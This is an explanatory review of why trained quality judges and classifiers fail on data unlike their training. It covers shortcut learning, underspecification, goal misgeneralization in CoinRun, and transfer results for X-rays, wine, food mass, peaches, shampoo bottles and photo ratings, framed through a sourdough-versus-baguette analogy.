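*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones. These models can score well on test data that match their training and still fail on other preference datasets. The paper proposes penalising a model for moving too far from the internal features it had before this training, on the view that those general features transfer better. This improved transfer in the experiments, but it does not guarantee success on a new dataset.

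*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes two ways developers can use extra labels. More preferences of the existing kind improve the reward model's fit to the kind of text it was trained on, while preferences on texts closer to the chatbot's current output reduce the mismatch between the training texts and that output. The paper gives no formula for dividing a labelling budget between the two.

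## Why do trained judges rely on cues that fail elsewhere?

Training rewards a judge only for agreeing with the labels, so it may learn shortcuts instead of what makes the bread good. Experiments have shown which cues models tend to learn and what happens when the setting changes.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position, and it learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures where position didn't indicate the answer. People would go by shape because they know what stars and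 moons are, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the same pattern in photographs. Networks that recognise cows on grass fail on cows at the beach, and networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Larger datasets don't remove the problem, because most of the cows in them are still on grass. A network's design also affects which cues it can use. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used position to tell stars from moons.

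A classifier can come to rely on a shortcut even when the intended cue is easy to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied simple classifiers on such tasks and traced the failures to two ways a misleading cue skews the training data, one geometric and one statistical. The strength of the cue also matters. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly a vehicle's colour was linked to its type. When the strength of this link rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks improved by 4.2%, but the truck score on test images without the colour bias fell by 21%.

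A medical study shows how much a shortcut can inflate a model's measured accuracy. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH Clinical Center. They then tested the model on new scans from both systems and on scans from a third system, in Indiana. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model reached 0.931 on the new scans from the two training systems and 0.815 on the scans from Indiana.

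A second network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image revealed the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image. The hospital is a strong clue to pneumonia, because about 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the scans without it came from the NIH. Given one scan with pneumonia and one without, a rule that uses only the hospital ranks the pair correctly 73% of the time, ties 25% of the time and is wrong 2% of the time. If a tie counts as half, its AUC is 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

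Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 thus reflects an inflated score at home. Within a single hospital system, where the hospital cue is useless, the same model reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana. To find out whether the cue also does damage, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rates of the two systems:

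| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a scan's hospital predicted its diagnosis, the better the model did on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on scans from Indiana. The decline is less certain than the improvement, because the Indiana data contained only 39 scans with pneumonia and each Indiana score could be off by about 0.09. A bakery would run the same risk if it trained a judge on pooled photographs from one excellent baker and one poor one, since the judge could learn to recognise the baker's trays.

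Later radiology studies have also found lower scores on new data, though they don't show that shortcuts were the cause. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model for detecting COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution.

### Equal on sourdough, different on baguettes

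The hospital cue improved the pneumonia model's score on data from the hospitals where it was trained, so any training aimed at raising that score would tend to make the model use the cue. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, *underspecification*, in which many rules reach practically the same score on the source product and arbitrary details of the training determine which one the developer gets.

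Suppose longer fermentation makes sourdough both more acidic and more aromatic, and the two cues have equal values in every training loaf. If each loaf's label is 0.6 times that shared value, any two weights that add up to 0.6 will fit. A judge with all the weight on acidity and a judge with all the weight on aroma give the same score to every sourdough, so more sourdoughs of this kind couldn't show which judge is better. But the judges disagree on baguettes whose acidity and aroma differ. Take one baguette with acidity 2 and aroma 8, and another with acidity 6 and aroma 4. The acidity judge prefers the second, scoring them 1.2 and 3.6, while the aroma judge prefers the first, scoring them 4.8 and 2.4.

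Which of these judges training produces depends on details unrelated to bread, such as the starting weights and the units of measurement. Because the two cues are equal in every loaf, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes. If both start at zero, both end at 0.3. If the random starting values are 0.2 for acidity and −0.2 for aroma, the weights end at 0.5 and 0.1, and the judge prefers the sour baguette. If the bakery records acidity from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, training from zero gives acidity four times as much influence as aroma. This effect of scale may partly explain why judges so often rely on conspicuous cues.

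D'Amour and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a genetic model that predicts eye pressure and, like the sourdough judge, is a weighted sum. Many genetic variants occur together, so developers usually pick one from each cluster to represent the rest. The team built 1,000 versions of the model with different representatives. All did about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their accuracy on non-British people varied far more. The rank correlation between the versions' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

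D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The average fell because pixelation makes photographs harder for any classifier, but the wider spread is the sign of underspecification. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. Other changes to the photographs revealed smaller differences between copies. When the brightness was altered, for example, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

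The problem also occurs in models designed for real use. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly the same calibration on each familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. A developer who trains only one copy cannot see such differences.

### Skilled at the game, wrong about the goal

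A system can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a program that learns by trial and error, starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

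A raw success rate can make this failure look like partial success. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a player that runs to the right will often hit the coin in passing.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. The original training levels had already varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

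For a quality judge, skill corresponds to measuring the item correctly, and the goal corresponds to the rule for what counts as good. A judge may measure a baguette's pores accurately and then score them by the standard for sourdough. The CoinRun agent contains something like a judge, called the critic, which estimates how promising a situation is. The critic had learned to base its estimates on location in the level, while the part that chooses the moves had learned to head right.

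The analogy has limits. The coin remained the right goal in every level, so the agent failed by the standard of its own training. But the move to baguettes involves concept shift, so even a judge that has learned the sourdough expert's taste perfectly can fail. The cause of an error is also harder to identify in a judge. We can see the agent run past the coin, but a wrong score might come from a bad measurement or from a bad rule. Langosco and colleagues note that the two are difficult to separate in models trained on labelled examples.

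Robotics offers a closer parallel, because a robot's learned reward function scores situations much as a quality model scores items. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The person means art supplies in general, but the robot may learn that packing a paintbrush is good and so give modelling clay an arbitrary score. Reward models for text can pick up misleading cues in a similar way.

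### A category missing from the training data

Sometimes the training data lack a whole category, and the model sorts the unfamiliar items into the categories it has. Park, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning enabled rapid detection of live bacteria*, trained a network to find three species of bacteria in microscope images, using colonies that had grown for three hours. On samples containing only food debris, the network misclassified 24.2% of the debris as bacteria. Chicken breaks up into rod-shaped fibres that closely resemble colonies of *Bacillus subtilis*, and the training images included no rod-shaped debris.

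Raising the network's confidence threshold for reporting bacteria did not solve the problem. At a threshold of 0.8, the network reported bacteria in more than 80% of the debris images for each food. At 0.999, it made almost no such errors on spinach and cheese but found only 21.7% of the real colonies. Park and colleagues added images of debris from chicken, spinach and cheese to the training set. At a threshold of 0.94, the retrained network reported no bacteria in the debris images and still found 94.4% of the colonies.

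Park and colleagues then tested the retrained network on food they had contaminated with fluorescent bacteria, whose glow showed which particles were really bacteria. The network found 123 of 133 colonies and mistook 7 pieces of debris for bacteria. This is good evidence that it works on the same three foods, but not that it would work on a fourth. The researchers also point out that real food contains harmless microbes, which the network did not learn to tell apart from dangerous ones.

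A judge trained only on sourdough can rate a baguette only as better or worse sourdough. Adding ungraded baguettes to its training data with the label "not sourdough" could teach it to reject baguettes, but not to grade them.

### What different tests reveal

Developers usually test a model on a random split, which means they train it on, say, 80% of the items, chosen at random, and measure its accuracy on the rest. This catches a model that has only memorised its training items, but it can't catch one that relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works just as well on the test items. Both the star-and-moon network and the pneumonia model did well on such tests.

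A held-out-domain test sets aside all the data from one group, such as one hospital or one kind of bread. A developer with grades for sourdough, rye, brioche and ciabatta would train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat for each bread. The results show how well the training method works when the test bread is one of those four and the other three are used for training. A baguette may still differ from the training breads in a way that none of the four differs from the others.

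WILDS is a collection of ten real-world datasets for tests of this kind, including satellite images and tissue samples. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that even methods that excel under artificial shifts still perform much worse under natural ones. An average over groups can also hide a bad failure in one of them. In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), one fake news detector averaged 88.65% accuracy, but this ranged from 97.37% on military news to 75% on science.

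Researchers have invented many training methods to prevent reliance on shortcuts, often by searching for cues that work the same way in every training group. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with seven image datasets and nine baseline algorithms. Ordinary training, when run carefully, matched the best results across all the datasets. Much of the earlier progress had come from inconsistent test conditions.

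Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also regard a method as incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. If a developer tries many settings and keeps those that score best on the held-out bread, that bread is no longer a fair test, because it was used to choose the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that DomainBed's protocol does not properly account for the pretrained weights the networks start with. These weights may already contain information about the supposedly unseen images.

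More recent results are less uniform. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that special methods help most when the shortcut is simple and changes strongly between groups, and less when the differences are subtle, as in DomainBed. In one experiment on handwritten digits with misleading colours, ordinary training on 500 images reached 69% on the shifted test, the best special method reached 74.5%, and a network that saw only grey images reached 82%. With 2,000 images the figures were 90%, 91.5% and 93%, so more data removed most of the advantage over ordinary training.

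*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports much larger gains from its own method, including a 38.9% gain on photographs of birds in which the background usually reveals the type of bird. But on the same benchmarks, most existing methods did poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The researchers also know what the shortcut is in these benchmarks, while a bakery usually would not know the shortcut in its own data.

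Any such comparison is unreliable when only a few items contradict the shortcut. If there are only two, a model can get both right by luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that the data used to choose settings greatly overstated how well the corrected models performed, and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings.

### Does a better source score help?

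The better of two judges on one product may also be the better one on another. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on more than 3,000 models, most of them image classifiers. It plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using axes that stretch out the values near 0% and 100%. The points often fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation between models when the shifted data were a fresh collection of the same kinds of photographs, and 98.4% when they were satellite images from later years.

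The models were usually less accurate on the shifted data, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Where accuracy on the shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on the original data, a developer who improves a model on the original data can expect it to improve on the shifted data too.

Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing on this task, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The wide variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

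A judge can fail when the relationship between a cue and the correct answer reverses. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) discusses coloured digits whose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training group and 80% in another, but the relationship is reversed in the test group. A rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Standard methods were accurate on the training groups but failed on the test group. Adding a third training group in which colour agreed 70% of the time did not close this gap, but adding one in which the relationship was already reversed nearly did. The equivalent for a sourdough judge would be to train it on a bread that acidity spoils as well.

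The regular lines are consistent with what D'Amour and colleagues found, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy differed widely, while the 50 copies of the image classifier all scored within a fraction of a point of one another. A bakery choosing between a judge that scores 70% on sourdough and one that scores 90% has some reason to prefer the second. If both score 90%, the line doesn't help the bakery choose. The bakery also can't find out whether baguettes follow a line until someone has graded baguettes, and it could then use those grades to compare the judges directly.

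### Does pretraining remove the shortcuts?

Developers now usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large, general collection of images or text. Pretraining seems to make models more robust on average, but they can still differ from one another. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger image classifier that shared the same large-scale pretraining. Their accuracy on the pixelated photographs averaged 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the other classifier. On low-contrast photographs, however, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models sometimes followed the same line as other models and sometimes a different one. On the tissue samples, pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable.

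*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for models that take both images and text, built from 124 real multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the picture. In one, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the question is about the weather. The best of 15 models answered 37.9% correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions.

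Yang and colleagues started from GPT-4o's mistakes on 55,911 questions and kept only the questions where they could attribute the mistake to a misleading cue. This selection was bound to make the test hard, so the scores don't measure how often shortcuts cause errors in normal use. Models from different developers do share these shortcuts, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used to select the questions, scored 27.4% on them and 78.8% on ordinary ones. All 15 models tested are from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

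Warning the models about misleading cues helped somewhat, but the best result was only 51.6%. Further training helped more. Yang and colleagues trained one model on artificial images containing some of the misleading cues, then tested it on cues absent from this training. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. They conclude that part of the model's normal accuracy had come from shortcuts.

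## How have quality models done on products they were not trained on?

To find out how well its sourdough judge works on baguettes, a bakery would want three results: the judge's accuracy on sourdough, its accuracy on baguettes, and the accuracy of a similar judge trained on baguettes. If the sourdough judge scores lower on baguettes, it may have learned the wrong rule for them, or baguettes may just be harder to judge. The baguette-trained judge's score helps to tell which. Few published studies report all three results. The tests described below used wine, plates of food, peaches, shampoo bottles, circuit boards and amateur photographs, and none tried a judge trained on one kind of bread on another kind.

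### Red wine and white wine

Wine is the closest parallel, because a public dataset covers both red and white vinho verde from northern Portugal, with the same chemical measurements, such as pH and alcohol, and the same kind of quality score. In *Deep into The Domain Shift*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on one colour and tested them on the other. They report 1,599 red wines and 4,598 white ones. Over 100 runs, networks trained on white wine averaged an R² of 0.131 on red, and those trained on red averaged 0.067 on white.

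These results are poor. An R² of 0.131 means the typical error is only about 7% smaller than if the network had given every red wine the average red score. An R² of 0.067 means it is about 3% smaller.

Ma and colleagues don't report how well a network does when it trains and tests on the same colour, so their result doesn't show a drop in performance. A taster's score may depend on aromas that a handful of chemical measurements can't capture. If so, even a network trained on red wine would predict red wine scores badly, and the change of colour would explain only part of the network's poor result.

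R² was above zero for both wines. It would have been below zero if the networks had scored the new wines too high or too low by as much as the scores usually vary, so the scale did not fail completely. R² also can't be larger than the squared correlation between predictions and scores, so that correlation was at least about 0.36 for red wine and 0.26 for white. Under the bell-shaped assumption used earlier for the invented bread judge, those correlations correspond to ranking accuracies of at least 62% and 58%, compared with the sourdough judge's 59% on baguettes.

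Ma and colleagues improved on these results without any scores for the new colour. Their method also uses the unscored wines, training the network so that its internal features take similar values and vary together in similar ways for both colours. R² rose to 0.201 on red wine and 0.177 on white.

They compared five other methods of the same general type. Two of these did worse than the plain network on red wine, and four did worse on white. The settings matter too. When Ma and colleagues matched the features only one at a time, R² on red wine was 0.181 with a penalty weight of 1 and 0.093 with a weight of 10, which is below the plain network's 0.131. A user without any scored red wines has no direct way of telling which setting helps, as the theory predicts. (Cai and Pu's wine predictions, mentioned earlier, had scored red wines to learn from.)

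### Weighing food from a photograph

*Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (Lian, 2026) separates ranking from scale much more clearly. Lian trained a pretrained image network to estimate the mass of a meal from one photograph, using 2,253 weighed cafeteria plates, all photographed from above by the same camera. Mass doesn't measure how good food is, but a gram is the same for every food, so differences in expert taste can't explain a wrong estimate.

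Lian then tested the network on three other datasets: studio photographs of standard portions, photographs of whole foods next to a coin, and laboratory photographs of Central Asian meals on trays. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the network ranked all the photographs correctly by mass, and a scale ratio of 0.5 means it typically predicted half the true mass.

| Photographs | Rank correlation | Scale ratio | Average error |
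|---|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria plates (source) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 19.7 g |
| Studio portions | 0.79 | 0.96 | 67.9 g |
| Whole foods from above | 0.75 | 1.02 | 44.7 g |
| Whole foods from the side | 0.79 | 0.76 | 55.0 g |
| Meal trays | 0.56 | 0.14 | 467.5 g |

The 19.7 g error is misleadingly low, because many test plates had near-duplicates in the training set. On a cleaner set of cafeteria plates, the error was 24.8 g.

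On the meal trays, the network did worse than always answering with the median mass from that dataset's training photographs, which gives an average error of 373.3 g. The likely reason is that the network had learned how many grams go with a certain amount of visible food at one camera distance and angle, and the trays were photographed from further away and often at a slant. The photographs of whole foods confirm this. They include a coin that shows how wide the scene is, and for the same object, a wider scene led to a lower estimate.

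The network failed differently on the studio portions. Their average scale ratio of 0.96 is close to 1 only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The ratio was 0.21 for a container of fruit yogurt, 0.36 for white rice, 2.67 for pita bread, 3.80 for saltine crackers and 6.87 for a breakfast cereal. It was below 0.67 for 30% of the 162 foods and above 1.5 for 25%. At these ratios the network would estimate 60 g of pita at about 160 g and 160 g of rice at about 58 g, so it would judge the pita to be heavier than the rice.

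Lian's explanation is that the network can estimate the amount of visible food but not its density. Density is therefore a missing cue, as defined earlier. Each food needs a different correction, so no single correction works for all of them. Dividing every studio estimate by 0.96 raised the average error from 67.9 g to 68.4 g.

The network still ranked portions of the same food well, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but counting the pixels that weren't white plate gave 0.90, a difference within the range of chance. All the portions of one food sat on the same kind of plate under the same camera, so larger portions covered more of the picture and the network could have ranked them by that alone. A bakery whose AI judge ranks baguettes correctly should check whether something trivial, such as size or colour, would rank them just as well.

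### What repaired the food estimates

Lian tried several repairs, including adding training photographs from the same dataset as the test photographs, but of other foods or trays. Adding studio photographs cut the error on studio portions from 67.9 g to 42.0 g, although none of the 162 test foods appeared in training. Adding tray photographs as well cut the error on trays from 467.5 g to 161.7 g and raised the scale ratio from 0.14 to 0.82 and the rank correlation from 0.56 to 0.87.

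The improvement came mainly from training on photographs similar to the test photographs. Adding studio photographs reduced the error on whole foods from 44.7 g to 36.0 g but left the error on trays almost unchanged at 463.6 g. A larger network trained on the cafeteria plates alone did no better on the other datasets than the smaller one. In cross-validation on the tray photographs, a network trained only on trays (58.8 g error) did about as well as one trained on all three datasets (58.6 g).

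For a known food, a single labelled photograph helped further. The procedure compares the labelled mass in that photograph with the network's estimate and multiplies the estimates for all other photographs of the food by

$$\left(\frac{\text{labelled mass}}{\text{estimated mass}}\right)^{0.75}.$$

In one series of brown rice portions, for example, the network estimated 123 g for a portion labelled 167 g, so the correction factor is (167/123)^0.75 ≈ 1.26. A full correction would be 1.36, but Lian applied only part of it because one photograph can be misleading. This reduced the average error on the other five portions from 48.7 g to 20.7 g.

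Across all the studio foods, this correction reduced the error from 42.6 g to 28.3 g. A second labelled photograph reduced it only slightly further, to 27.3 g, and a third to 26.7 g. The network did contribute more than pixel counting, since the error was 48.0 g when Lian scaled the labelled mass by the area of the food without using the network.

These results are probably better than a user could expect in practice. The labelled photograph had the same plate, angle and lighting as the photographs it corrected, so it captured the error they shared. A reference photograph from another kitchen would add its own framing error. The studio labels are also standard weights from a food database rather than measured weights, so some of the remaining error may come from the labels. For example, half of a small wedge of angel food cake and a quarter of a large one are both labelled 16.975 g.

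Lian also gave each estimate a range that was supposed to contain the true mass 90% of the time. The range did so for 89.8% of the cafeteria plates, 32.1% of the studio portions and 0.9% of the trays. Without training photographs from the new datasets, the network was no more accurate on them than a general-purpose vision-language model that had never trained on weighed dishes.

### A peach that breaks the rule

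A study of peaches provides a real example of a cue that is misleading on a new product. In *Noncontact Acoustic Vibration Method for Firmness Evaluation in Multiple Peach Cultivars*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that estimates firmness without touching the fruit. A short jet of air makes the peach vibrate, a laser measures the vibration, and a neural network estimates firmness from the strength of the vibration at each frequency. To label each peach, the researchers pushed a thin probe into it and measured how steeply the force rose, in newtons per millimetre.

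The physical idea is that stiffer objects vibrate faster, so firmer peaches should have higher resonant frequencies. These are the averages for the three cultivars in the study:

| Cultivar | Firmness (N/mm) | First resonance (Hz) | Second resonance (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hujing | 2.01 | 841.7 | 1293.2 |
| Jinqiuhong | 4.63 | 900.3 | 1401.9 |
| Dongxue | 6.07 | 665.7 | 1403.8 |

Hujing and Jinqiuhong fit the rule, but Dongxue is the firmest and has the lowest first resonance. A straight line through the averages for Hujing and Jinqiuhong would predict a firmness of about −5.9 N/mm from Dongxue's first resonance, which is impossible. A line based on the second resonance would predict about 4.7 N/mm, which is still too low but correctly ranks Dongxue as the firmest. A developer who had only the averages for Hujing and Jinqiuhong could not tell from them which resonance is safer to use.

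The table compares cultivars, so it doesn't show that firmer Dongxue peaches vibrate more slowly than softer ones. The usual rule may well hold within each cultivar. Wang and colleagues point out that resonance also depends on size, shape, density and internal structure. One rule might cover every cultivar if a model also had this information, but with frequency alone the rule appears to change between cultivars.

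Wang and colleagues therefore gave their network the whole frequency spectrum instead of the resonances alone. They trained it on a mixture of all three cultivars, 471 peaches in total, and it reached an R² of 0.807 on peaches held back for testing. Part of this score may come from telling the cultivars apart, much as the hospital cue inflated the pneumonia model's score. The cultivars differ so much in average firmness that a model could reach an R² of roughly 0.6 by recognising each peach's cultivar and predicting that cultivar's average. This estimate combines the published averages with the spread of the test values. It also implies that the network accounted for only about half of the variation within a cultivar.

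Wang and colleagues tested the network on 120 peaches of a fourth cultivar, Baifeng, which it was not trained on. They say that it had "limited accuracy" on these peaches and transferred poorly, but they give no figure. The failure also can't be attributed to the cultivar alone, because the Baifeng peaches were harvested in 2025 and the others in 2024.

The researchers then retrained part of the network on 96 of the Baifeng peaches to improve its estimates. They left the early layers unchanged because they thought these had learned general features of vibration. They let the last of the pattern-finding layers change slowly and let the final layers, which combine the features into a firmness estimate, change freely. On the other 24 peaches, the retrained network had an R² of 0.712.

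This R² is lower than 0.807, but the two aren't comparable because the Baifeng test contains only one cultivar, so the network can't gain anything by telling cultivars apart. Its typical error was also smaller on Baifeng, at 0.54 N/mm compared with 0.92, partly because Baifeng peaches vary less in firmness. The larger doubt is that the test had only 24 peaches, which by a rough calculation gives a plausible range for R² of about 0.45 to 0.87.

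Wang and colleagues also don't report how well a new network would do if trained on the 96 Baifeng peaches alone. So although 96 labelled fruit were enough to get a fairly good model for a new cultivar, we can't tell how much the first 471 peaches contributed.

### New bottles on the production line

A factory that changes its packaging faces a version of the bread problem. For *Prototype-Guided Dynamic Domain Modulation and a Large-Scale Multi-SKU Benchmark* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues collected 13,119 photographs of shampoo bottles from production lines. The bottles come in 48 variants that differ in brand, label, size or packaging. Annotators drew boxes around seven kinds of defect, including scratches, leaks, bubbles and folds. Li and colleagues trained detectors on 38 variants and tested them on the other 10, and all seven kinds of defect occur in both groups.

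The main measure is average precision, which is high if a detector finds most of the defects with few false alarms. A detection counts only if it gives the right kind of defect and its box overlaps the annotator's box enough. The best of the 23 detectors scored 40.8 out of 100 when the required overlap was 50%, and 8.9 when it was 75%. Its average score over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, the standard summary, was 16.0. At one fixed confidence threshold, it found 67.7% of the defects on the new bottles, but only 38.3% of the boxes it reported matched a real defect.

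A factory could hardly use such a detector without human checks. Li and colleagues give no score for new photographs of the 38 familiar variants, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the bottles being new. Folds make up 47% of the test defects, and their edges are often blurred. Human annotators might disagree about where a fold ends, so a detector could lose points on folds even on a familiar bottle.

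The winning detector is Li and colleagues' own. It estimates which familiar variants a new bottle resembles and adjusts itself accordingly. Without these adjustments, the same detector scored 15.1, which is 0.9 points lower. The training used one fixed random seed. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a model trained with different seeds can differ noticeably on unfamiliar data, so showing that a gain of this size is reliable would take several runs.

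Changes in factory conditions can also affect different parts of a judgment in different ways, even if the product stays the same. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection*, entered a competition on finding defects in circuit boards under unfamiliar lighting, dirt and production conditions. Their model scored 0.826 for locating defects on their own test data, but only 0.489 on the official test. Its score for deciding whether a board was clean or defective rose from 0.543 to 0.696. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, the overall score fell only from 0.596 to 0.564. The official test may have contained boards that were easier to classify, so the rise doesn't prove that the model improved, but the results do show that one combined score can hide a serious failure.

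### Why random splits flatter a model

Li and colleagues avoided testing the detector on a random fifth of the photographs from all 48 kinds of bottle, because a random split can put almost identical bottles in both the training and the test set. The test would then measure how well the detector handles small variations on what it has already seen.

Lian's cafeteria plates show how large the effect can be. The cafeteria often photographed a plate several times as staff added ingredients, so two photographs taken seconds apart could show nearly the same food. In a randomly chosen test set, 84% of the plates had such a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with 6% in a test set that kept related plates together. The average error was 19.7 g on the random set and 24.8 g on the set that kept related plates together. Within the random set, the network came within 10% of the true mass for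 58% of the plates with a near-duplicate and 40% of those without one. To check whether the plates with near-duplicates were easier, Lian used the general-purpose model, which had not trained on any of the plates. It did equally well on both groups.

A bakery could easily make the same mistake. If it photographed every loaf from five angles and randomly put 80% of the photographs in the training set, each test photograph would have about a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of showing a loaf that also appears in the training set. The judge could then match the photograph to that loaf and repeat its grade.

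Keeping all photographs of a loaf in either the training set or the test set would solve this problem, but only a held-out-domain test, like the one Li and colleagues ran on bottles, shows how well the model judges a new kind of bread. Wang and colleagues' score of 0.807 for peaches comes from a split that put all three cultivars in both the training and test sets, so it measures performance on new fruit from cultivars the model was trained on.

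### Ratings of amateur photographs

The most encouraging results come from models that rate the technical and visual quality of photographs. In *Blind Quality Assessment for in-the-Wild Images via Hierarchical Feature Fusion*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2023) used six collections of everyday photographs rated for quality by ordinary viewers. They trained a network on five collections and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each collection had served as the test. They also trained a version on parts of all six to show how well the network does when it has trained on photographs from the same collection as the test.

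| Test collection | Rank correlation, collection included in training | Rank correlation, collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| CLIVE | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| BID | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| KonIQ-10k | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| SPAQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| FLIVE | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| FLIVE Patch | 0.77 | 0.63 |

On the first four collections, the network kept most of its ranking accuracy. The low figures for FLIVE are mainly due to the collection, not the transfer. Most of its photographs have similar, high ratings, so there is little difference in quality to rank, and the network did poorly even after training on FLIVE itself (middle column).

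Training on several collections helped. A network trained only on KonIQ-10k had a rank correlation of about 0.80 on CLIVE. Joint training on five collections raised this to 0.85 for the same part of the network, and averaging the scores from all five parts raised it to 0.87.

Sun and colleagues did not expect the rating scale to carry over from one collection to another. Each collection had its own viewers, instructions and conditions, so a rating of 70 in one doesn't mean the same as a 70 in another. They therefore built a network with a shared stage that extracts features from the photograph and a separate scoring stage for each collection that turns those features into a rating on its scale. This design makes sense if viewers in every collection notice the same faults but rate them on different scales. A new collection has no scoring stage of its own, so the network can only rate its photographs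 on the scales of the old ones.

However, all six collections contain the same kind of product, and viewers probably judge them by similar standards, so the change is milder than the one from sourdough to baguettes. Even here, a cue can mislead. The network tends to give low scores to dark or blurred photographs, including some that the photographer made dark or blurred for artistic effect.

Older methods did much worse when the kind of fault changed. QAC, which does not train on viewers' ratings, had a rank correlation of 0.88 on one collection of artificially damaged photographs, 0.24 on another, and 0.07 on CLIVE, a collection of real snapshots.

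### Ranking, scale and pass marks compared

The studies measured different things, and some did not measure what a user would most like to know:

| Study | Did the ranking survive? | Did the scale survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Lian, food mass | Partly, but a pixel count ranked portions of one food equally well | No, the error depended on the camera and the food |
| Wang and colleagues, peaches | Not reported | Probably not, but there is no figure |
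| Ma and colleagues, wine | At least weakly, with no same-colour result to compare | Not completely lost |
| Li and colleagues, bottles | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sun and colleagues, photographs | Mostly, in four of six collections | The researchers did not expect it to |

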